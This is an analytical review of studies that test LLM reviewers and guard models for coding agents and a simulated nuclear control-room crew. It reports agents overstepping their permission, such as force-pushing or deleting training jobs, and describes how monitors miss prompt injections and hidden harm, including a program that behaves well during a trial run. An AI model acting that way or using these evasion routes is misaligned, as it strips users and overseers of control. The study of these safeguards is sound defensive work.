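Many comparisons of guard models don't involve a guarded model. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank Capital One, is typical. AdaGuard reads a list of policies with each prompt, gives a verdict on each policy, and can decide whether to reason first. The researchers compared it with other guards on six sets of labelled examples.

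When AdaGuard chose when to reason, its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 90.3% and it took 7.5 seconds per example. With reasoning switched off, it scored 89.3% and took 2.6 seconds. Whether the extra point is worth nearly five seconds depends partly on whether the guarded model would have given harmful answers to any additional prompts caught with reasoning, which the test cannot measure.

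Like precision, F1 depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 91% if 57% of prompts are harmful, but below 2% if only one prompt in a thousand is.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, answers and the reasoning that models write before answering. It used 5,000 exchanges from four models, with unsafe content labelled by a vote of three other language models. They labelled 57% of the prompts unsafe but only 45% of the answers, even though two of the four models were edited versions that rarely refuse. Guard models that judged prompts well didn't always judge answers well. For example, WildGuard's F1 was 86% on prompts but 70% on answers.

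Wu and colleagues score prompts and answers separately, as most guard benchmarks do when they cover both. But their data link each prompt to the answers it produced, so researchers could calculate how many of the prompts that led to unsafe answers each guard would have stopped. That would directly estimate conditional recall for those four models.

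## Do reviewers of coding agents' actions reduce harm?

In the largest comparison with people, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people blocked 14%. It is less clear how much harm reviewers prevent compared with letting the agent run unreviewed. Reviewers do worst when the danger depends on information they don't have, such as who owns a file or what a script contains.

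### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer approves actions in place of the user. Since version 2.1.283, this has been the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As Anthropic explains, auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers:

- **Actions that run at once.** These include reading and searching files, which change nothing, and anything the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that allows every Python command, because the reviewer would otherwise never see the riskiest commands.
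- **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, on the grounds that developers can check them later through version control.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and tasks handed to other agents all go to the reviewer.

The review has two stages. In the quick first stage, the reviewer gives only a one-word verdict, and any action it allows runs immediately. If it doesn't allow the action, the same model reads the same input again, reasons about it, and gives the final verdict.

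At both stages, the reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at judging actions that went too far. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The reviewer's prompt lists a few exceptions and more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or disabling logs. It also instructs the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

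### Actions that went too far

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for *overeager* actions, in which an agent exceeds its permission while trying to help. For the March 2026 test, Anthropic collected 52 such actions from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode's reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 tool calls that Anthropic employees' agents made in ordinary work.

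The agent had proposed all 52 actions, so its own judgement had not prevented them. The reviewer's 83% recall is therefore close to its conditional recall for a user who would otherwise skip permission checks and has no sandbox. The benefit is smaller for someone who reads every permission prompt carefully, since people had already refused some of these actions. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a model might also find harder to spot.

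Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user wrote "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which the user hadn't authorised. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

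The number of blocks in real use is poor evidence that the reviewer works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode works. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Gusto could therefore see this many blocks even if its agents never tried anything dangerous.

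Some individual blocks are more persuasive evidence that reviewers reduce harm. Inside Anthropic, the reviewer stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers that run software) and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Such cases show that a single block can prevent a great deal of damage, but not how often the reviewer misses a harmful action.

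Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the new version is better, but because Apollo inserted the attacks itself, the test doesn't measure how often an agent would have attempted them.

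### People judging the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison with human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Auto mode judged the same commands:

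| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers and auto mode disagreed 806 times, and auto mode was right 800 of those times. By McNemar's test, chance can't explain a split this uneven. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% is less certain than it would seem from the number of testers, but this is very unlikely to explain the 75-point gap.

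The table also shows that a tester's approval would add little to auto mode. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

Testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live database might read prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, although not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were "clearly" dangerous, which makes people's failure to stop them more striking, but the result is weak evidence about commands whose danger is harder to see.

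Fatigue seems to explain part of the failure. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Real users may be even less protected than the testers. About half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

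Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in this study. Auto mode probably didn't outperform the testers just by blocking more, since its false-alarm rate on employees' tool calls was only 0.4%. Willison, who in March had argued for sandboxes over AI-based protection, now agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

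### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

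Auto mode was opt-in at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. Users who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work with manual approval, which would make auto mode look safer even if it had no effect. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer, which gives it more time to do damage.

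The harm rate among flagged sessions also depends on how many harmless sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63 in each mode. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harm rate among those is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions make a flag more likely, the rate is 2.4%. These invented numbers match Anthropic's percentages exactly, even though both modes have the same amount of harm in this example. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

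A model assigned the grades, and Anthropic doesn't report that people checked them. The difference held at every level of severity, so it doesn't depend on the severity threshold Anthropic chose, but consistent bias in the grading or in the choice of sessions would also affect every level. The comparison is consistent with the testers' results but adds little to them. Randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other would have been much more informative.

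### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review judges only requests to leave Codex's sandbox, a narrower job than that of Claude Code's reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Auto-review receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation. OpenAI says Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

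In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 requests reached the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In a separate sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had already approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. Some of the refusals in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct, because people who approve nearly everything also approve some dangerous requests.

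OpenAI measured recall on test sets that included synthetic cases:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% |

In MonitoringBench, a session counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one of its actions. This is easier than judging single actions, because in a long session even a false alarm could count as a catch. OpenAI says that the reviewer allowed most of the missed injections because it judged them not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. OpenAI doesn't give the size of any of its test sets, so the precision of the results is unknown.

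None of these tests ran the agent without the reviewer, and Auto-review's marginal effect depends heavily on what it replaces. It can prevent a lot of harm if it replaces Full Access, the Codex mode that removes the sandbox. If it replaces a sandbox that the agent can never leave, it can only increase harm, by approving a bad request, and its benefit is that the agent gets more work done.

### Prompt injection with and without a reviewer

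Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios and did not show them to Anthropic. In each scenario, text from a tool or web page was meant to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or do similar damage. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times with each model, both in the mode with a reviewer and in a mode that skips permission checks. The results below come from Anthropic, and the counts for GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated from the percentages Anthropic reported.

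| Guarded model | Attack success without review | Attack success with review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

The test had almost no room to show an improvement on the Claude models because attack success was already close to zero without a reviewer (a *floor effect*). The average success rate of 0.09%, over three models with 720 attempts each, is about two successful attacks. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a one in seven chance that all 2,160 attempts failed. Even though no attacks succeeded with auto mode, the real success rate for each model could be up to about 4%, by the rule of three applied to 72 scenarios.

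Many attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded under Full Access, and switching to Auto-review stopped about 69% of them. But we can't attribute all of this reduction to the reviewer, because the switch also turns on the sandbox. Likewise, auto mode adds both a reviewer and the probe that scans tool results for injected instructions.

Restricting an agent's access can greatly reduce attack success without relying on a language model. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched the security settings of six coding agents on and off, with GLM-5.2 as the guarded model. Blocking unauthorised network access cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but also lowered task completion by 24.5 percentage points. A setting that skips confirmations raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an LLM reviewer, but both show that a permission mode can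 greatly change attack success by other means.

To isolate the reviewer's effect in Codex, testers would have to keep the sandbox on in every configuration. They could approve every request to leave the sandbox in one configuration, refuse every request in another, and let the reviewer decide in a third. Comparing the first with the third would show how much harm the reviewer prevents, and comparing the second with the third would show how much harm it allows.

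The test is also a poor way to compare the two companies' reviewers. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at a lower one. Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, which removed the original tools' built-in safeguards. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and didn't adapt them to the models or reviewers in the test. Willison asked for independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of five runs in each of three small tests.

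### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 routine but deliberately ambiguous requests in April. The agent had to delete old branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. Some requests named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to touch, usually next to similar items that were off limits.

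The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. A Claude Opus model labeled each one by comparing it with the answer key. A person checked 50 of those labels and agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer saw | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits it never saw | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

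Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions (95% interval: 74% to 87%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. Among the actions that did reach it, the reviewer still missed 70% of the unsafe ones. It also blocked safe actions slightly more often than unsafe ones, so blocking at random would have worked about as well.

The share of unreviewed actions depends partly on how the test simulated the outside world. A file in the project folder represented cloud storage, and the agent edited that file when it couldn't find the proper command. With real cloud storage, such an edit would usually delete nothing. Leaving file edits unreviewed matters more in projects that keep the settings of live systems in ordinary files, because an automated process may apply a change without anyone looking at it.

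Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent on the same tasks without permission checks. It finished 38 of 128 tasks correctly and safely without auto mode, and 42 with it. With auto mode, it did better only on restarting services (19 of 32, up from 14) and slightly worse on deleting stored files (6 of 32, down from 7). With only one run per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. The score also mixes safety with usefulness, because a task fails if the agent either does damage or can't finish the work. Auto mode could therefore have prevented more harm than the score reflects while blocking some legitimate work.

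The reviewer's poor results also depend on what information it had. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule that the action broke. For example, a request to delete old files for a range of tickets didn't say whose files the agent could delete, but the answer key allowed only the user's own.

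These misses are only partly due to the test. Anthropic says that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name, the reviewer should block the action because the agent guessed the target. A reviewer that followed this policy strictly would have stopped many of the unsafe actions without knowing the missing rules, but it would also have blocked many correct guesses.

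Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify which environment, owner and piece of software the request covered, and replayed the recorded actions.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request / scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request / scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
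| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, so the reviewers became better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones, not just stricter. However, the sentences added to the requests came from the answer key, and real users would probably leave something out. Claude Code's results also varied considerably between runs, with its reviewer missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three trials on the original requests.

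The errors that remained in Codex had a different cause from those Anthropic described in Claude Code, whose reviewer had often identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 forbidden actions. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible.

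Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped their reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to block. With the original requests, 91 of the 384 runs had ended with a forbidden change. On these tasks, a clearer request prevented all the harm that the reviewers had missed.

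### Running the command first

Even an exact request doesn't help a reviewer if the danger is inside a program that the command runs. A developer may ask an agent to run `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the project. A file called the Makefile determines what the command actually deletes. In one project it may delete a temporary folder, and in another the source code and its entire history. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell these cases apart.

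*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system from Singapore Management University that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command in the container with the network disconnected and records what it does. It then writes a short report of files changed, passwords or keys read, and attempts to connect to a server. An LLM approver reads the report along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result and shows the agent the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

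The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks that each involve some danger, such as leaking a password. For the other set, YoloFS-Ext, they built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also destroys a file. Each dangerous task has a *safe twin*, with the same request, files and command but a harmless version of the tool. Blocking the command in a safe twin is therefore a false alarm.

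In all the runs below, the guarded model was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. "Basic" is the simple agent program that comes with SABER.

| Reviewer | Agent program | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | Hidden harm: harm | Hidden harm: safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CAPER | Basic | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
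| Auto mode | Claude Code | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |

The first two rows measure CAPER's marginal effect directly, because the agent and its program were the same with and without CAPER. CAPER prevented about two thirds of the harm on SABER and almost nine tenths on the tasks with hidden harm. The researchers built both CAPER and the second set of tasks, which hides harm where CAPER looks for it, so the SABER result is the better guide to other uses. They also corrected SABER's scoring rules after finding false positives. Under the original rules, CAPER still cut harm from 22.9% to 9.0%.

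The researchers didn't run Claude Code without a reviewer, so auto mode has no unreviewed baseline. Its harm rate on SABER was 14.8%, lower than the basic agent's 19.7%, but some of the difference may come from Claude Code itself. On the tasks with hidden harm, auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 4 of 102 cases, and it also blocked 4 of the safe twins. Its reviewer ran on an OpenAI model, not the Claude model that Anthropic ships. The fairest comparison is within Claude Code, where replacing auto mode's reviewer with CAPER cut harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine tenths on the hidden-harm tasks.

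The researchers tested what the report of effects adds by giving the same approver different information about the tasks with hidden harm. In one version, a language model read the command and the files it used, then predicted the command's effects.

| What the approver saw | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
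| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report, the approver prevented most of the harm, but largely by blocking everything that looked suspicious. Blocking 61.8% of commands at random would have cut harm from 71.6% to about 27%. Predictions of a command's effects reduced harm at least as much as observations did, but with predictions the approver still blocked most of the safe twins. Observing the effects therefore helps mainly by allowing the approver to let harmless commands through. With a weaker approver, the report cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

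The report of observed effects may also be more useful to the approver than the conversation. When the approver saw only the command and the observed effects, harm fell from 7.8% to 1.0%, and it blocked no safe twins. Each task was run only once, so the difference needs confirmation, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its reviewer did better with a shorter transcript.

Who reads the evidence, and when, also matters. Another system in the study, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and let it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 tasks with hidden harm, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when CAPER made the decision in the same agent program.

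CAPER adds little delay or expense. It adds about half a second to each allowed command, on top of about three seconds for the approver's decision, and the report raises the cost of a SABER task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. Blocked work may be a bigger problem. On SABER, CAPER blocked 24% of all commands, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, down from 57.4% without review. SABER has no safe twins, so nobody knows how many of those blocks were mistakes.

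An attacker who knew about CAPER could write a program that behaves well during the trial run and does its damage later. Neither set of tasks includes such an attack. CAPER also disconnects the network during the trial run, because it can't undo anything that happens outside its container. The branch deletion that Anthropic logged would happen on a shared server, so a trial run would show only a failed attempt to connect. The approver would have to judge the deletion mostly from the command and the user's request, as auto mode does.

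## What did a safety advisor change in a simulated control room?

Lee and colleagues added an LLM safety advisor to NRT-Bench, their simulated nuclear control room, and made four comparisons of attack success with and without it. On average, the advisor lowered attack success by about 3 points whether GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the crew, which is too little to distinguish from chance. In one comparison, with the plant running normally and every guardrail on, attack success fell from 20.8% to 1.4% with the advisor when GPT-5.4 mini ran the crew, but rose from 33.3% to 43.1% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

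The experiment is still valuable because it turns a reviewer on and off within a larger guardrail stack and measures harm directly in the simulator. Most tests of reviewers for coding agents changed the sandbox or the agent program along with the reviewer, or included no run without a reviewer.

### The crew, the plant and the attacker

Five LLM agents run the plant. The senior reactor operator is in command, the reactor operator and turbine operator each control one side of the plant, and a field operator does low-impact work. The fifth agent, the safety advisor, reviews the others' decisions. Real control rooms have a similar post, the shift technical advisor. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text, the *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, this post dates from after the Three Mile Island accident, and its holder advises the crew during abnormal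 or emergency operations.

The plant is a text simulation with 14 variables, such as coolant temperature and containment pressure. From these and the state of the equipment, code works out whether each of six safety functions is intact, degraded or lost:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- the heat sink that carries this heat away
- integrity of the coolant system
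- integrity of the containment building
- control of radioactivity

An attack succeeds if any of the six is lost.

The attacker is another LLM agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It can write to the crew as an outsider, as someone posing as management or maintenance staff, as a supplier, or through a compromised assistant that the operators may consult. Each session lasts up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker gets a short summary that includes whether its message was blocked and whether any safety function was disturbed, and it can use this to revise its next message.

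Lee and colleagues list ten optional guardrail layers, most of them fixed rules:

1. limits on which role can take which class of action
2. a two-person check for high-impact actions
3. a separate veto channel for the safety advisor
4. a check of senders' signatures
5. a requirement to cite a procedure
6. mandatory disclosure when a message claims urgency
7. a lock against silencing certain alarms or bypassing safety systems
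8. a limit on how many messages one sender can send
9. a lock on procedure documents
10. a combined setting that turns on the whole set

With these turned off, code still assigns each action a level of authority, and a rule-based stand-in for a human supervisor must still approve high-impact actions. The baseline crew is therefore partly defended, and the experiment measures what the advisor adds.

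### The advisor in four settings

The main experiment tested all eight combinations of two scenarios, two guardrail settings and two advisor settings. The plant either ran normally or had a small leak of reactor coolant, the optional guardrails were all off or all on, and the advisor was either absent or in the advice-only mode. Lee and colleagues didn't test the overridable or final veto modes. They ran 72 attack sessions per model for each combination, but dropped a few sessions because of simulator errors.

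The table gives the attack success rates in all eight configurations, with the advisor's effect in percentage points calculated from them.

| Scenario | Optional guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini: without → with advisor | Change | Claude Haiku 4.5: without → with advisor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | 26.4% → 18.1% | −8.3 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Normal | On | 20.8% → 1.4% | −19.4 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
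| Accident | Off | 23.6% → 40.3% | +16.7 | 40.8% → 33.3% | −7.5 |
| Accident | On | 29.2% → 29.2% | 0 | 44.4% → 33.3% | −11.1 |
| Average change | | | −2.8 | | −3.4 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the second row, which they call their cleanest evidence that a defence run by an LLM can't be treated like a fixed rule, because its contribution depends on which model runs it.

The pattern reverses in the third row, the accident without optional guardrails, where the advisor raised attack success for GPT and lowered it for Claude. Judged by this row alone, GPT's advisor would seem to be the dangerous one. Across all four settings, Claude did better with the advisor in three, and the 11.1-point fall in the last row is larger than the rise in the headline.

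The advisor's estimated average effects on GPT and Claude differ by less than a point. Each estimate is based on about 288 sessions with the advisor and 288 without, so the margin of error is roughly 7 points for GPT and 8 for Claude, even if all the sessions are independent. The advisor's average effect on either model could therefore be moderately useful or slightly harmful.

### How much of the headline could be chance

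The rise for Claude, from 24 successful attacks out of 72 without the advisor to 31 out of 72 with it, is weak evidence by itself. If the advisor had no effect, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about 23% of the time. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of about 25. The researchers would have needed about 390 sessions per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size.

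The fall for GPT is much harder to attribute to chance. Successful attacks dropped from 15 to 1, and if the sessions were independent, chance would produce such a lopsided result about once in 4,000 tries.

The advisor's effect differed by 29 points between the two models, with a fall of 19.4 points for one and a rise of 9.8 for Claude. The 95% interval for this difference (the interaction) is about 11 to 48 points. If the sessions are independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Within this row, the difference between the models is therefore fairly convincing, even though the rise for Claude isn't.

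The evidence for this gap is weakened because the 72 sessions in each configuration are 36 groups of attack strategies with two trials each, and trials in the same group may tend to end the same way. If they always do, which is the worst case, each configuration has only 36 independent results, and the chance of so large a gap rises to about one in 35.

The other problem is that this row stands out because of its result. The table has four rows, and a large gap in any of them would have been equally notable. Across four rows, at least one gap this unlikely would appear by chance about one time in nine under worst-case clustering, and less than one time in 100 if the sessions were independent. Narrowing that range would require the results for individual strategy groups.

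Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their sharpest result comes from a single configuration at one random seed, and say readers should treat the largest effects as "motivating rather than definitive" until someone repeats the experiment with other seeds. They argue that the general conclusion holds across several configurations, but the table supports a slightly different version of it. Claude's four changes vary no more than one would expect if the advisor had the same small effect everywhere. GPT's four changes vary far more, and if the sessions were independent, chance would produce that much variation less than once in a thousand tries. The advisor helped GPT in normal operation but made no difference or did harm in the accident. This pattern was also found after the fact, but it suggests that the situation may matter as much as the model.

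The 16.7-point rise for GPT is the strongest sign in the table that an advisor can increase harm. In a single comparison, a result this unusual would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But this is the worst of eight results, and the chance of seeing at least one this unusual among eight is more than 20%.

### What changed along with the advisor

Even a large repeat of the same experiment wouldn't show whether Claude's advisor gave worse advice or Claude's operators used it worse, because one model plays every role in a crew. To find out, the researchers would need at least one crew whose advisor and operators are different models.

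Lee and colleagues instead report from the logs that Claude's advisor approved a substantial fraction of the false-authority requests that GPT's advisor vetoed. This would be surprising, as *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 never acted on such claims in two other evaluations. Lee and colleagues give no counts, so it is hard to know how much of the difference these approvals explain. Showing that the approvals caused harm would require tracing individual sessions from the approval to the lost safety function.

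The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the attacks. The caption of its main table describes an "identical attack workload", and the discussion of the logs says the two advisors judged the same messages. But the text explains that the attacker wrote new messages for each model, and that the results therefore reflect both a crew's robustness and the attacker's luck. The second account fits the design better, because an attacker that reacts to the crew's behaviour won't write the same messages each time.

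The attacks also differ between the sessions with and without the advisor, so the table gives only net changes. An advisor that stopped ten attacks and enabled ten others would appear to have no effect, which is the result the table shows for GPT in the accident with guardrails on.

The advisor's authority is also unclear. Every session with an advisor used the advice-only mode, which the paper defines as having no veto, yet the paper also reports that GPT's advisor vetoed requests. The guardrails may explain this, because the full set includes the separate veto channel, which an appendix describes as meaningful only when an advisor is present in this mode. If that channel worked, the headline result compares a crew without an advisor to one whose advisor could stop actions, and only the rows without guardrails measure the effect of advice alone.

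In that case, averaging the two kinds of row separately would make more sense. With guardrails on, when the advisor may have had a veto, it changed attack success by an average of −9.7 points for GPT and −0.7 for Claude. With guardrails off, the averages were +4.2 and −6.2. These figures are even less precise than the overall averages, but they show how much the interpretation depends on a detail the paper leaves unclear.

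NRT-Bench also has no results for harmless requests, so the 1.4% rate could partly come from a crew that refuses nearly everything. This matters particularly in the accident scenario, where the crew has to act to protect the plant. Lee and colleagues say they separately log unsafe actions taken without an attack, but they report no attack-free sessions, so the table doesn't show how often the leak alone causes a crew to lose a safety function.

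Three of the five researchers work at AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that sells automated red teaming and a guardrail system. The other two work at KAERI, the Korean nuclear research institute. AIM Intelligence has a commercial interest in the finding that guardrails need testing with each new model, because it sells such tests. A more practical concern is that the attack agent's internal components are proprietary, so outsiders can replay its recorded messages but can't repeat the adaptive attacks that produced the main result.

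### The guardrails had mixed effects too

Readers can see the effect of the optional guardrails in the same table by comparing rows with the same scenario and advisor setting.

| Scenario | Advisor | GPT: change with guardrails | Claude: change with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Absent | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| Normal | Present | −16.7 | +9.8 |
| Accident | Absent | +5.6 | +3.6 |
| Accident | Present | −11.1 | 0 |
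| All sessions | | −6.9 | +2.1 |

In Lee and colleagues' table, the guardrails reduced GPT's attack success by 11.1 points in the accident with the advisor and raised it by 5.6 points in the accident without the advisor. Their text mistakenly places the 11.1-point reduction in the accident without the advisor. The error matters because they also say that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration. Both models have at least one configuration in which the guardrails lowered attack success and one in which they raised it.

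The overall fall for GPT is barely large enough to rule out chance, and chance could easily explain the rise for Claude. The 9-point difference between the models would occur by chance about 9% of the time, which is suggestive but not enough to conclude that the guardrails protect one model and expose the other.

The researchers suggest that Claude may put more of its harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which gives their guardrails less to act on because the rules apply to recognisable structures, such as action requests, citations of procedures and escalations. This is plausible, and it would be a good reason to test even fixed rules with each guarded model. But it explains only why the guardrails might fail to help Claude, not why attack success would rise, and the paper gives no count of how often each model wrote in prose.

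### Replaying 149 attacks

Lee and colleagues ran a paired replay of 149 recorded sessions against four models so that the attacker's luck would not affect the results. The two new models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B, have open weights.

The ranking of the original two models reversed in the replay. In the adaptive sessions, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time against Claude and 23.7% against GPT. In the replay, they succeeded 8.7% of the time against Claude (13 sessions) and 11.4% against GPT (17 sessions). Gemma's rate was 12.1% and Qwen's was 11.4%. A difference of four sessions could easily be chance, so the replay doesn't show that Claude is safer than GPT, but it also doesn't support the idea that Claude is much weaker.

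The breakdown by type of attack changes in the same way.

| Attack type | Adaptive: GPT | Adaptive: Claude | Replay: GPT | Replay: Claude | Replay: Gemma | Replay: Qwen | Sessions replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 37.8% | 54.2% | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% | 31 |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% | 41 |
| Claimed urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 48 |
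| Extracting hidden instructions | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% | 29 |

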